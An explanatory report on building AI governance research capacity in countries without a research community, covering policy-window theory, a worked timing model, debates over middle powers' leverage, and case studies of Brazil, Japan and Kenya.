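# Building AI governance research capacity in countries without an existing research community

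## What these countries lack, and why timing matters

AI governance research is the study of how laws, institutions, standards and agreements should shape the development and use of artificial intelligence. Its questions range from whether a regulator can check a hospital's diagnostic software without seeing the source code to whether states should agree on limits to the most capable systems. Researchers come from law, economics, computer science, political science and the civil service. In a handful of rich countries, a minister with a question about AI can consult several experts with differing views, but in most countries the minister would struggle to find even one.

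A research community is a group of researchers on a subject who know and criticise each other's work and have jobs that let them continue it. Three scholars who publish on AI law but never read each other's work and rely on short-term consultancies are not a research community. Capacity is broader and includes the people, institutions and money that let a country analyse AI policy for itself. A ministry can have some capacity without an academic community around it, and a country can have good scholars whom officials never consult. Field-building is deliberate work to increase the number, skill and standing of people in a field. Running a fellowship is field-building, while writing a paper as a fellow is research, though the same person often does both kinds of work.

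### How wide the gap is

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that more than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by June 2026. More than half of high-income countries had one, but among 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports particular momentum among lower-income economies, which presumably means countries a step above the poorest. The Global Index on Responsible AI, produced by a South African think tank, found a national AI policy or equivalent in 73 of 135 countries, using data up to September 2025, as reported in Zawya's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

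Laws are much rarer. The European Union adopted its AI Act, which covers AI in every sector of the economy, in May 2024. The World Bank counted six economies outside the EU with laws that broad: Japan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam, all in 2025, and Uzbekistan in 2026.

Africa shows how recent most of this activity is. The African Union adopted its *Continental AI Strategy* at a meeting in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024. The Kenyan outlet Capital FM reported that only six of the Union's 55 members then had a standalone strategy of their own: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal.

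A strategy is weak evidence of capacity, however. A government can commission one from consultants or adapt a neighbour's, and the World Bank warns of "isomorphic mimicry", the habit of copying another country's best practice without the means to enforce it. Where a country had an active framework on some aspect of responsible AI, the Global Index found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the Global South, according to Zawya. Of the frameworks in the Global South, 78% were non-binding, against 42% in the Global North. Funding is part of the problem. In a survey that the World Bank reports, 43% of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15% in high-income ones. Countries that buy AI from abroad need expertise too, because some people in a country have to understand what its systems can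 and cannot do, whether it has "bought, borrowed or built" them.

That last phrase comes from the UN advisory body that also produced the most quoted number in this area: 118 of the UN's 193 member states take no part in international AI governance. Two Shanghai academics repeated it in July 2026 in an opinion piece for the Chinese news service ECNS (2026), and the World Bank reprinted the underlying chart a month later. The number goes back to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the advisory body's final report. Its members looked at seven initiatives from outside the UN system:

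- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit (2023)
- the ministerial declaration of the Seoul summit (2024)

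Of the states counted, 118 had endorsed none of the seven: 48 of 54 in the African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of 23 in Eastern Europe. All 29 in the group of Western European and similar states had endorsed at least one.

The count is sound within its limits, but it measures something narrower than people often assume. It included only states' own endorsements, so membership of the African Union or the EU did not count. The sample left out the UN's own instruments, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, in which developing countries took a large part. It also included initiatives by groups with restricted membership. Only the G7 members appear in all seven initiatives, because no other country could endorse a G7 statement. The United Nations body itself acknowledged that selectivity is understandable while governance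 is new and states are still experimenting.

The figure is also more than two years old, and a recount would surely come out below 118. Yoder and Randolph (2025) reported in *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* that 64 nations had since signed the statement of the February 2025 Paris summit, and that the Council of Europe convention had 41 signatories by May 2025. The Global Partnership had 46 member countries from February 2026, according to the OECD. In July 2026, ECNS reported, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a new AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, and the UN held the first session of a dialogue on AI governance that is open to every state.

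A tally of signatures on AI declarations would still not measure expertise, because a foreign ministry can sign a declaration that nobody in the country has studied, and a country with good researchers may have no declaration open to it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, states that over 100 countries "have no meaningful voice". That may well be true, but showing it would require more than a tally of signatures. One would have to know who drafted the texts and who in each delegation could have drafted them differently.

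### What early investment can produce

Money spent before a government asks for help can produce talent, public attention and prepared proposals.

People usually become AI governance researchers in stages. An introductory course finds those who are interested, and a fellowship then gives some of them a stipend, a mentor and a research project to finish. After that, somebody has to offer them a job. The job costs the most because the salary recurs every year, but without it the people the programme has trained leave for another career or another country.

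The clearest numbers come from AI safety, the neighbouring field that tries to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that recommends this work, puts the field at a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. One course provider, BlueDot Impact, has a staff of seven and has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full-time in the field. Many of them would have joined anyway, so a funder wants to know the courses' counterfactual impact, which is the difference they made compared with what would have happened without them. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The credit is proportional to that assumed figure, so at 2% it would be about 20 careers.

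Journalists, broadcasters and campaigners draw public attention to AI. The Tarbell Fellowship, for example, teaches writers the fundamentals of AI reporting and supports them while they work in professional newsrooms. Other groups produce podcasts, videos and scenarios for a general audience. But they do not control what this attention leads to. 80,000 Hours describes some critics who think the AI safety field has done more harm than good so far, by advertising AI's economic potential or by tying safety to liberal politics. In a country where only a few people speak on the subject, one of them can tie it to one political side for years.

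A prepared proposal is a policy that researchers work out before anyone asks for it, in enough detail that officials could adopt it. Researchers pick a decision that the government will probably face and find out which ministry has the legal power to make it. They draft the text, estimate the cost, show the draft to the officials and companies it would affect, and revise it. The result may be a whole bill or just the terms of reference for an AI safety institute (a government body, like the one Australia has created, that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks). A draft can be useful even if it isn't adopted. California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, but 80,000 Hours thinks it was probably many policymakers' first encounter with the subject.

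Copying a foreign law is quicker but requires care. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared AI rules in the EU, the United States and China with the technical tools those rules presuppose, and found that many of the tools did not exist. For example, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and obliges the developer to notify the European Commission. *Position* found that in 2024 there was no method for verifying whether somebody was training such a model. A country that copies the clause also copies this verification problem, and needs at least one person able to notice it.

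### Policy windows

The standard political science argument for starting this work before the government is interested comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Over four years in the late 1970s, Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government about health and transport policy. He wanted to know why officials suddenly take up some subjects and ignore others that look just as serious.

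His account has three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they ought to fix, because a statistic worsens, a disaster happens or complaints about an existing programme pile up. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups propose, criticise and recombine ideas, often for years. The ideas that survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable and compatible with the specialists' values. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A pressing problem may therefore have no workable solution yet, or a good solution may go unused through several governments.

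A policy window is a short period in which a government is ready to act on an issue and open to proposals. Some windows are predictable, such as those created by a budget cycle or an expiring law. Others follow an accident or the appointment of a minister who wants an issue to champion. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened many windows for AI. According to the United Nations body, international AI initiatives accelerated sharply in the following year.

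An open window leads to policy change only if somebody joins the streams. Kingdon called that person a policy entrepreneur: someone inside or outside government who puts time, reputation and money into an idea in the hope of a later return, and who attaches it to whatever problem has the government's attention. One of his examples is Paul Ellwood, a Minnesota physician. In 1970 the Nixon administration wanted a health initiative, and Ellwood had one ready, a form of prepaid group care that he called the health maintenance organisation. In 1973 Congress passed a law to promote these organisations.

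Policy windows close for several reasons. Officials may feel that they have dealt with the problem, whether or not they have. They may try, fail, and decline to spend more effort on it. The event that opened the window may fade from the news, or the minister who cared may move to another post. A window can also close because nobody had a usable proposal ready, and this is the only one of these reasons that preparation directly removes. Talent and prepared proposals belong to the policy stream, while public attention mainly affects the problem stream. A small group of researchers has almost no influence over elections and changes of government.

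Kingdon studied only the United States, where parties are weak and the legislature is independent of the executive. In the 1990s Nikolaos Zahariadis applied Kingdon's account to privatisation in Britain and France. He concluded that where parties are strong, the governing party's ideology has most of the influence that Kingdon had attributed to public mood, interest groups and turnover in government. Supporters of a good proposal may therefore have to wait for a sympathetic party to take power, or find allies in several parties. In 2015 Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer argued for distinguishing two windows in parliamentary systems, one in which a subject reaches the agenda and a later one in which a majority adopts a text, with coalition partners bargaining before the second.

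Studies from poorer and less democratic countries changed Kingdon's account more. Valéry Ridde used it to explain what happened to a health policy in Burkina Faso after its adoption. Patients paid the new fees, but the exemption promised to the poorest was not put into practice, since nobody with influence treated their exclusion as a problem. Xufeng Zhu studied China's 2003 abolition of a system for detaining migrants without residence papers. The scholars who campaigned against the system demanded something officials could not readily do, and the pressure led the government to find its own way of ending it. This is evidence against Kingdon's view that feasibility helps an idea survive.

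In 2016 Michael Jones and colleagues counted 311 journal articles that had applied this account between 2000 and 2013, covering 65 countries, though many used only some of its parts. In most such work, researchers start from a policy change and look back for the window. This helps explain why a proposal succeeded but is of little use for estimating how often windows open, which a funder deciding whether to start early would most like to know.

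### A worked example

Suppose that in a hypothetical country, a window has a 20% chance of opening at the start of each year and lasts one year. A new team's lead time, the time from its first funding until it can give a government useful advice, is three years. A funder pays for eight years and cares only about the first window.

There is a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that the window opens in one of the first three years, before the team is ready, and a 17% chance (0.8⁸) that it does not open in eight years. That leaves a 34% chance of the outcome the funder hopes for, in which the window first opens in years four to eight, with a useful team in place.

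Small groups can also dissolve, for example when a founder emigrates or a university closes a post. If a ready team has a 10% chance of dissolving each year from year four, and this risk applies before that year's window can open, the 34% falls to about 27%.

On these assumptions, a team that starts when the window opens will always be too late, because it needs three years and the window lasts one. A team that starts early will usually fail too, but it has some chance of succeeding.

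Shortening the lead time helps more than extending the funding. Twelve years of funding instead of eight raises the 34% to 44%, and no further extension can raise it above 51%, because the rest is lost in the first three years. Cutting the lead time from three years to one, still with eight years of funding, raises the 34% to 63%. A funder might do this by hiring people who already know the government well and teaching them about AI, instead of training graduates from the beginning.

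All these figures give the chance that a team is in place when the window opens. The chance that the team changes the outcome is lower, perhaps much lower, because officials may ignore it or another group may have offered them the same idea.

The result depends heavily on the window being short and opening only once. The table leaves out the risk of dissolution and assumes that funding lasts as long as each case requires.

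| Windows | Team started in year one | Team started when the first window opens |
|---|---|---|
| One, lasting one year | 34% | 0% |
| One, lasting three years | 63% | 0% |
| One, lasting four years | 83% | 83%, in the last year of the window |
| Recurring, one year each, over 8 years | 67% | 34% |
| Recurring, one year each, over 20 years | 98% | 90% |

With a four-year window, the late team still arrives in time, and its funder spends nothing if no window opens. The early team still has a head start, which may matter a lot if the government settles the main questions in the first year. If windows recur, the case for starting early weakens more slowly. Over eight years, the early team's advantage is about 33 percentage points, almost the same as the 34 for a single short window. Over twenty years, it shrinks to eight points, and the early team's funder has to pay salaries throughout.

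Real cases fall between these rows. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it three years later. In June 2026, according to the World Bank, EU governments approved amendments that delayed most of the obligations on high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Anyone who missed the first negotiation had a second chance within two years. Some windows are scheduled in advance. The African Union plans a midterm review of its AI strategy in 2027, according to Capital FM. A team with a three-year lead time that started work the month the strategy was adopted would be ready in July 2027.

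## The arguments for and against starting early in a country that builds no frontier AI

A team can be in place when there is an opportunity to shape policy and still change little, because its government may have no control over the technology. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). A funder who can pay only one salary might reasonably fund a position in Washington rather than in Brasília or Abuja.

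People who would rather put resources into AI governance research in Brasília or Abuja usually argue that domestic rules protect people when international agreement fails, and that each contribution matters more because so few others do this work there. They add that policies spread from country to country, and that the field would otherwise miss able people in these countries.

### Reasons to start

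One adviser, who has drafted AI policy recommendations for governments and institutions in countries including Chile, Lesotho, Malaysia and Israel, regards national law as a last line of defence. The US government has already rolled back President Biden's executive order on AI, and lobbyists may yet weaken the EU's rules. In many countries, the most likely source of harm is a ministry, a police force or a procurement office, and domestic law binds all of these. In *Why the global AI safety agenda cannot see African harms*, published by Tech Policy Press, Liz Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa argues that many of the harms Africans experience come from how institutions deploy AI systems, not from the models' capabilities alone.

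This is a good argument about harms that occur where AI is used. It is much weaker for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects), which many AI safety funders care about most. A law in Lesotho can stop a ministry from buying a faulty fraud detector, but it has no effect on how a Californian company trains its next model.

On neglect, the same adviser reports that some consultations drew fewer than ten public submissions. Governments often copied international frameworks with minor changes. One policy document wrongly described the Council of Europe's AI treaty as open only to European countries, an error that anyone who had read the treaty could have corrected in a paragraph.

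The value of a submission also depends on how many people the rule covers and how likely the government is to act on what it reads. Suppose that every submission gets an equal share of a government's attention, and that a rule matters in proportion to the number of people it covers. One of ten submissions in a country of 2 million people then has a share worth 200,000 people, while one of a thousand in the EU, with 450 million people, has a share worth 450,000. On these invented figures, the EU consultation is the better choice unless the small government is more than twice as likely to act on a submission. It may well be, since a ministry without experts is poorly equipped to dispute a competent submission. But a consultation can also draw few submissions because local organisations know the ministry has already decided, and the adviser gives no example of a submission that changed a text.

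Estimates of neglect also depend on which work the estimator knows about, as a debate about Nigeria showed in March 2026. In *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, Oladimeji (2026), writing from Ibadan, estimated that no more than about ten people in Africa were doing AI safety work, most of them without dedicated support. Oladimeji, who holds an appointment with the ITU, described African countries taking part in its negotiations with little technical capacity and almost no exposure to AI safety ideas. A reader replied with a list of existing work: the ILINA research programme under Cecil Abungu, a new centre set up by Sumaya Nur Adan, a hub on AI safety, peace and security at the University of Cape Town, and a white paper from the Global Center on AI Governance. Oladimeji had not heard of Adan's centre, and conceded that more was happening than outsiders could see.

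The people on that list have the same complaint. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) quotes Samuel Segun of the Global Center, who called Africa's perspective "vitally missing" from the conversation. Both sides can be right, because there may be researchers whose work is not read by the people who set the international agenda. These researchers may not read each other's work either, in which case they are not yet a research community. If so, a funder would do better to pay for salaries and meetings at existing groups than to found another one.

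Part of the gap is linguistic, and a foreign expert cannot easily fill it. *Epistemic exclusion of the Hausa language in AI safety* describes a translator's attempt to put an AI safety concept on a flyer for schoolchildren in Gombe, northern Nigeria. Hausa had no established term for the concept, and the nearest phrase often failed to convey it.

There is good evidence that policies spread outward from very large markets. Exame's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial (PL 2338)* (2026) notes that Brazil's AI bill, which sorts systems by risk, resembles the EU's approach. The argument for starting early requires policies to spread from a country like Brazil to its neighbours or to the great powers, and its supporters mostly argue only that this could happen. An American researcher who recommends national policy work abroad describes a wargame with teams for the United States, China and the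 EU. For most of the game, the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other while AI companies ignored the EU's policies. Near the end, the EU team announced a treaty to halt the race to superintelligence, and the other two teams signed it. The researcher adds that wargames are not reality, and the EU is not a small country.

In AI debates, a middle power is a country with real international influence other than the United States and China. A civil servant from one lists more ordinary routes to influence. Such a government can fund safety research, offer neutral ground for talks, and take positions in the OECD and the UN. It can also restrict exports of what chipmakers need, but only a few places, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, supply anything whose loss would hurt them.

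One argument for starting early is that a strong student in a country with no AI governance researchers may never learn that the career exists. It is unclear how much an early program would change this, because the strongest students are also the most likely to find a foreign fellowship on their own. Students who go abroad for a fellowship may not come back.

### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, agrees that middle powers need more people who understand AI, but he thinks most of the people already working there have the wrong aim. His *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026) addresses advocates who worry about catastrophic risks from advanced AI and try to use middle powers to influence developers in the United States and China. These advocates have promoted safety laws in the EU and Britain, lobbied governments to press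 Washington, looked for ways to extract safety concessions from it, and sought signatures for a global treaty. Leicht also includes domestic market-access rules in this approach if they would require a foreign company to change how it develops a model.

Leicht argues that none of this works. The EU AI Act is the landmark attempt, and he grants that the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI is an effective tool. But he expects that once a requirement becomes burdensome, the developer will enlist the US administration and the EU will give way. He thinks international efforts fare even worse, because no American government will let other countries dictate its AI policy. In his view, the only public account of what success would take is a paper by the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI. As he describes it, middle powers would have to threaten to sabotage critical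 digital infrastructure. He praises the paper's honesty and takes it as proof that the aim is unachievable, since every member of such a coalition would gain by defecting.

Leicht also expects the prospects for regulating foreign companies through access to one's own market to worsen. This approach works best when mid-level officials settle the details before politicians notice, which he suggests is how the EU's data protection law succeeded. AI is now a top-level political issue on both sides of the Atlantic. In Kingdon's terms, the window for this kind of influence has closed, and Leicht does not expect a Democratic administration in the US to reopen it.

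Leicht thinks the attempt itself damages advocates' credibility, in America because opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import, and at home because advocates are asking a government to use scarce bargaining power for the benefit of the whole world. Some European advocates hesitated to support more computing capacity in Europe because they feared adding another competitor to the AI race. Ministers who notice such choices will give less weight to their advice on subjects where they could help. Talent and funding are also limited, so Leicht thinks advocates cannot simply add the work he favours to the existing programme.

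That work concerns what happens when AI arrives. Criminals and terrorists may find rich, poorly defended middle powers attractive targets, and since these governments cannot regulate the models, they have strong reason to pay for defences. If AI replaces workers, the United States can tax the companies that profit, while a middle power may lose wages to American companies and have nothing to tax. If military AI spreads unevenly, a government that sees its advantage slipping may start a war. Leicht wants funders to invite proposals on these subjects and mentorship programmes to take on people who want to study their own countries' position. He calls the number of able people who now drift into US-focused work instead "staggeringly high". *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers*, written by a Canadian reader who recognised this description, reports that a highly competitive job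 at an American organisation had until then seemed the only way to contribute.

Leicht later wrote about the economic side. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), he and Dean Ball argued that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (June 2026), he proposed that they build data centres for American companies in exchange for guaranteed access to models, and keep the factories and machines that the AI supply chain needs. He estimated that a joint frontier model for a group of allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years, and said such a model would probably not be built.

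### Replies, and the capacity that survives

Some replies dispute the claim that middle powers have no leverage. A May 2026 essay in Forethought's newsletter argues that they have some and should use it first to secure access to frontier AI, and then to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to crush them. The second demand concerns how developers build their systems, which is the kind of influence Leicht had dismissed, though the motive is national interest. Leicht himself said in the June interview that a coalition building its own model would have to threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory chips to obtain American hardware. So he accepts that some middle powers can put pressure on the United States. They still disagree about what that pressure could achieve, and Leicht's position seems sound here, because the United States could provide access through a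 sale but would have to give up its lead to agree to a slowdown.

Few countries that lack AI governance researchers own such a bottleneck anyway. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together. Cooperation addresses the problem of size, but not Leicht's point that coalition members have reasons to defect.

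Oladimeji raised a different difficulty in the discussion of the Nigerian post. Leicht writes for countries with working institutions and enough economic weight for other countries to take notice of their interests, whereas Nigeria must get into the negotiations before it can choose what to ask for. Leicht and Ball make the same distinction between middle powers and the least developed nations, which they say lack functioning economies and bureaucracies to transform. Oladimeji also argued that no one has to choose between national interest and global safety, because a Nigerian official who understands misuse and failures of oversight can both protect Nigerians and contribute at the ITU. However, Oladimeji's experience supports Leicht on tactics, because Nigerian officials respond poorly to talk of existential risk but respond at once to the fear that the value of Nigerian work and data will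 flow to San Francisco.

Leicht's discussion of the AI Act is also in tension with one of his footnotes, where he says that safety advocates played a substantial part in passing the Act and doubts that it would have passed over their opposition. If so, a small group changed a major law, and the failure he describes is one of enforcement. Advocates in a country that starts now could aim for rules their own government can enforce.

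In *The Future's Not Set*, Guywj worries that Leicht's essay on a $500 billion "moonshot" could become a case for doing nothing, because it dismisses anything smaller as self-deception and the moonshot is politically impossible. The January essay is less open to this complaint because it gives a government plenty to do.

The objection does not apply to most forms of capacity, which are useful whichever side is right. A Chatham House paper of February 2026 recommends that countries audit their supply chains for specialist strengths, review foreign purchases of strategic AI assets, and negotiate long-term access with frontier companies. This work takes staff who know the local economy and law as well as the technology. The need for such staff became obvious in June 2026. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts that a US export-control directive that month required Anthropic to bar foreign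 nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the controls ended. A hospital or bank that depended on them would have wanted its own government to have planned for a loss of access. Training officials, testing systems before a ministry buys them, and researching jobs and cyber defence are also useful whichever side is right.

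If Leicht is right, a proposal that is useful only if foreign developers obey it is not worth preparing, and an organisation known mainly for demanding a global treaty is in a weak position. If Leicht is wrong, a trained analyst can move to international questions within months, but a campaign group cannot change its reputation that fast. Leicht notes that quick changes of position have already made the safety movement look two-faced. This favours spending early money on people with general skills and deciding later what to demand.

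### Brazil: early caution and a slow bill

In 2023 an organiser of Condor Camp, a project that looked for talented Brazilian university students and introduced them to existential risks, described the previous year of field-building in developing countries with practically no AI safety community. The account reflects conditions at the time, but few others describe such work first-hand.

The organiser divided the period into three phases. In the growth phase, which lasted until November 2022, money was available even for experiments. Talking about advanced AI seemed odd but carried little risk, since hardly any developing country had a reason to act on it. Organisers tended to present AI together with pandemics and nuclear war as a threat to future generations, which was awkward in places with urgent problems of their own.

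The crisis phase began with the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose money had supported the field. Other funders also slowed down, and scandals over racism and sexual harassment damaged the effective altruism movement, to which AI safety was then closely tied. In Brazil, India and Mexico, professors and other experts warned newcomers, including Condor Camp participants, that the work resembled a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. Some projects received money months later, after their people had left. The organiser explained that young people in poorer countries more often help to pay their families' bills and feel they cannot risk a career in an unstable field.

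The mainstream phase began in March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. Warnings of extinction reached Brazil's national news. But many interest groups were competing for officials' attention, and an official who sat through one amateurish meeting could easily turn to somebody else.

The organiser worried most that poor work would discredit the subject before good work arrived, but also that field-building might speed up AI itself. The organiser had met people who emigrated for fellowships because of safety arguments and ended up in companies making AI more capable. The most talented people would probably have found international opportunities anyway. The organiser acknowledged that all of this rested on anecdotes.

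One organiser advised newcomers to start with something small and educational, such as a study group of colleagues, to seek criticism early, and to approach powerful decision-makers only after building a track record. In the organiser's view, newcomers who immediately thought of influencing regional policy were usually making a mistake. But the organiser was openly unsure about this, because attention might fade before cautious groups were ready, and whoever moved first might set the terms of the debate.

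Brazil's AI bill offers a rough check on that doubt. Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in 2023, building on a draft that a commission of jurists had prepared the year before. Brazil had lawyers able to write an AI law while it had almost no AI safety community, and a funder who looked only for such a community would have missed them. The Senate passed the bill in 2024. It would impose stricter duties on riskier systems, give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and make developers pay for copyrighted training material. It would also ban some uses, including autonomous weapons and the prediction of crimes from personality traits, according to Brasil 247's *Regulamentação da IA deve ser votada na Câmara*.

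Brazil's AI bill then stalled in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, because members disagreed with parts of the Senate's text, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso*. In May 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, promised a committee report by 9 June and a vote within the year, according to TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*. By July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. On 5 November the committee was still waiting for the opinion of its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, with about 40 related bills attached and no vote scheduled, according to Chamber records cited in The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). A rival bill from February 2026 covers only sectors where an error can lead to the loss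 of lives, rights or essential services, according to Diniz and Redondo (2026) in *Regular a inteligência artificial sem sufocar o futuro*. The outcome matters to many people, because Brazil is the world's third-largest user of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI figures that Diniz and Redondo cite.

A group that followed the cautious advice from mid-2023, with a lead time of three years, would have missed the Senate's work entirely and been ready in mid-2026, while the Chamber was still undecided. By then the bill's structure was in place, and any change the Chamber makes sends the text back to the Senate, a step that Ribeiro hoped to avoid. The group could still have helped adjust a clause, but it would have struggled to replace the bill's design.

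Concern about extreme risks did not need a local field to reach Brasília either. Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026) reports that, at a conference on 11 November, Ribeiro mentioned the risk of losing control of AI and attributed the worry to leaders of large AI companies, including American ones. He also said that lawmakers had no settled models to guide them, and he wanted rules that could change often. Local researchers could still help, because somebody has to work out how such rules would operate under Brazilian law.

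### Japan: is money the constraint?

Condor Camp's organiser had seen people leave when grants ran out, and many field-builders conclude that money is what they lack most. Japan is a useful test because it is rich and already has an AI safety institute. In August 2026 Esa Koskinen, volunteer director of the group AI Safety Tokyo, published *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, based on about 120 hours of work on the finances and grant applications of Japanese AI safety groups. Koskinen estimated that another $2.1 million would raise the number of full-time staff from 2.5 to 44 in 2027. That is about $51,000 for each additional person, but Koskinen puts the full cost of employing a mid-career researcher at $60,000, so the funding needed may be closer to $2.5 million. Even at $60,000, a researcher costs roughly half as much as in the United States.

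The groups on Koskinen's list have around 100 researchers, board members and volunteers, perhaps with some overlap, and almost no budget. People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications during the year and won only tiny sums for event venues. About a dozen of Koskinen's contacts came to Japan, worked on AI safety for some months, failed to find funding and left the field. An annual safety conference that began in Tokyo took place in Oxford in 2026.

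An engineer at a Tokyo company that evaluates AI models for the government disagreed with this diagnosis, arguing that money helps only if a country has already chosen a research speciality. Japan's institute had not made clear which problems it wanted to solve, so talented researchers could see no career in moving there. Singapore and the Philippines had chosen specialities and were keeping at least some of their people.

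Koskinen's own figures partly support the engineer. Japan's AI safety institute has about 30 employees and a budget of $56 million, almost 27 times the funding gap Koskinen wants to fill, yet none of the money reaches groups concerned with existential risk. Koskinen blames ministries whose goal is to attract investment in AI, leaders who keep executive jobs at technology companies, and payment rules that make small grants expensive to administer. Another $10 million for the institute would probably not change that. Koskinen also lists unclear plans, but only fourth among five reasons why applicants fail or never apply.

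The volunteers do lack money, specifically for salaries. They have a training course, a seminar series and people who want full-time posts, and agreeing on a national speciality would not fund those posts. Both writers have an interest in their answer, since Koskinen runs one of the groups that would receive the funds and the engineer's employer holds government contracts. But they agree that people leave because they cannot see a career in Japan, which makes the length of a grant as important as its size. Most successful research grants there have covered six to twelve months, so a team that needs three years to become useful would have to win three to six in a row.

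## Kenya: training researchers before the government wrote its AI strategy

Kenya had people training in AI governance research before its government had an AI policy. The ILINA Program, a research fellowship for young Africans, began in 2022, and the government started consulting on a national AI strategy in April 2024. Kenya also had more to build on than most countries. Its Data Protection Act of 2019, enforced by a data protection commissioner, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects. Kenyan companies were already using AI to assess borrowers and detect fraud in mobile payments. According to *Bridging global and local influences* (Onunga, 2026), Kenya still lacked an authority responsible for AI and had few specialists.

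Two organisations with ties to Strathmore University in Nairobi have tried to enlarge that pool. One mostly teaches officials, and the other teaches students and recent graduates.

### A law centre that took up AI

The Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) is a research centre at Strathmore. CIPIT's web page *Artificial Intelligence* describes about five years of work on AI in Africa, which puts the start around 2021. In March 2023 the centre held a conference on the state of AI in Africa, and followed it with a report and a policy brief for lawmakers. Its publications include a paper on how governments in sub-Saharan Africa should design AI strategies and another on whether Kenya and South Africa need their own AI laws. The work probably got started faster because the law centre already existed.

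CIPIT also runs a four-month fellowship that teaches regulators and other officials the basics of AI, ethical frameworks and regulatory practice. Two cohorts have finished. The first had six fellows from East Africa and ended on 4 July 2025, according to CIPIT's *AI Policy Fellowship Wrap Up Ceremony*. If it lasted the usual four months, it began a few weeks before the government launched its strategy on 27 March. The course came too late to prepare anyone to write the strategy, but the fellows may have used what they learned on the 2026 bill and draft policy.

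The same is true of one of the centre's larger grants. Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law* records $200,000 for October 2025 to September 2028, about $67,000 a year. Core support pays an organisation's general costs rather than those of a single project, and three years of it is unusually secure for this field.

### The ILINA Program, step by step

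Cecil Abungu coordinates ILINA while working on a doctorate at Cambridge and lecturing at Strathmore Law School, according to *Cecil Abungu*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). ILINA looks for talented people across Africa and introduces them to large, neglected problems, which in 2024 still included animal welfare and pandemics as well as AI.

The ILINA Program held two online information sessions in March 2024 and closed applications for that year's round on 12 April. Undergraduates could apply for a seminar, either in person in Nairobi or online from elsewhere in Africa. Recent graduates who wanted a research career could apply for the fellowship, which included the seminar. By 2026 the fellowship had two tracks, according to *Junior Research Fellowship*, an AI-written listing on the effective altruism movement's website. ILINA sought a background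 in the social sciences or humanities for the governance track, and programming and quantitative skills for the technical track.

The seminar is taught in weekly classes. Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* lists twelve for the 2025 edition. The first two explained computers, coding and deep learning to people who might never have studied them. The third was about whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe and whether people overstate that idea. Six more covered companies' safety policies, audits, how much evidence should justify stricter rules, control of computing power and training data, access to information about models, and legal liability. The last three taught participants how to choose a research question, review the evidence, write up their work and find readers. Participants read specific articles of the EU AI Act, and Abungu warned them that most of the examples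 would come from the United States and the EU.

Fellows then carry out a project with a mentor. In 2024 the project ran from early September to late November, at a minimum of 20 hours a week, and paid $3,500. In 2026 it ran from August to November and paid $5,000. Both stipends come to about $15 an hour at the minimum hours, excluding the seminar, so the larger one mostly pays for a longer project. ILINA had hoped to pay $12,000, a figure that has also circulated as the stipend. Abungu sought the money on Manifund, a public fundraising website for charitable projects, to match what other AI risk fellowships offer. The appeal was still $79,950 short, roughly the cost of six $12,000 stipends and some travel.

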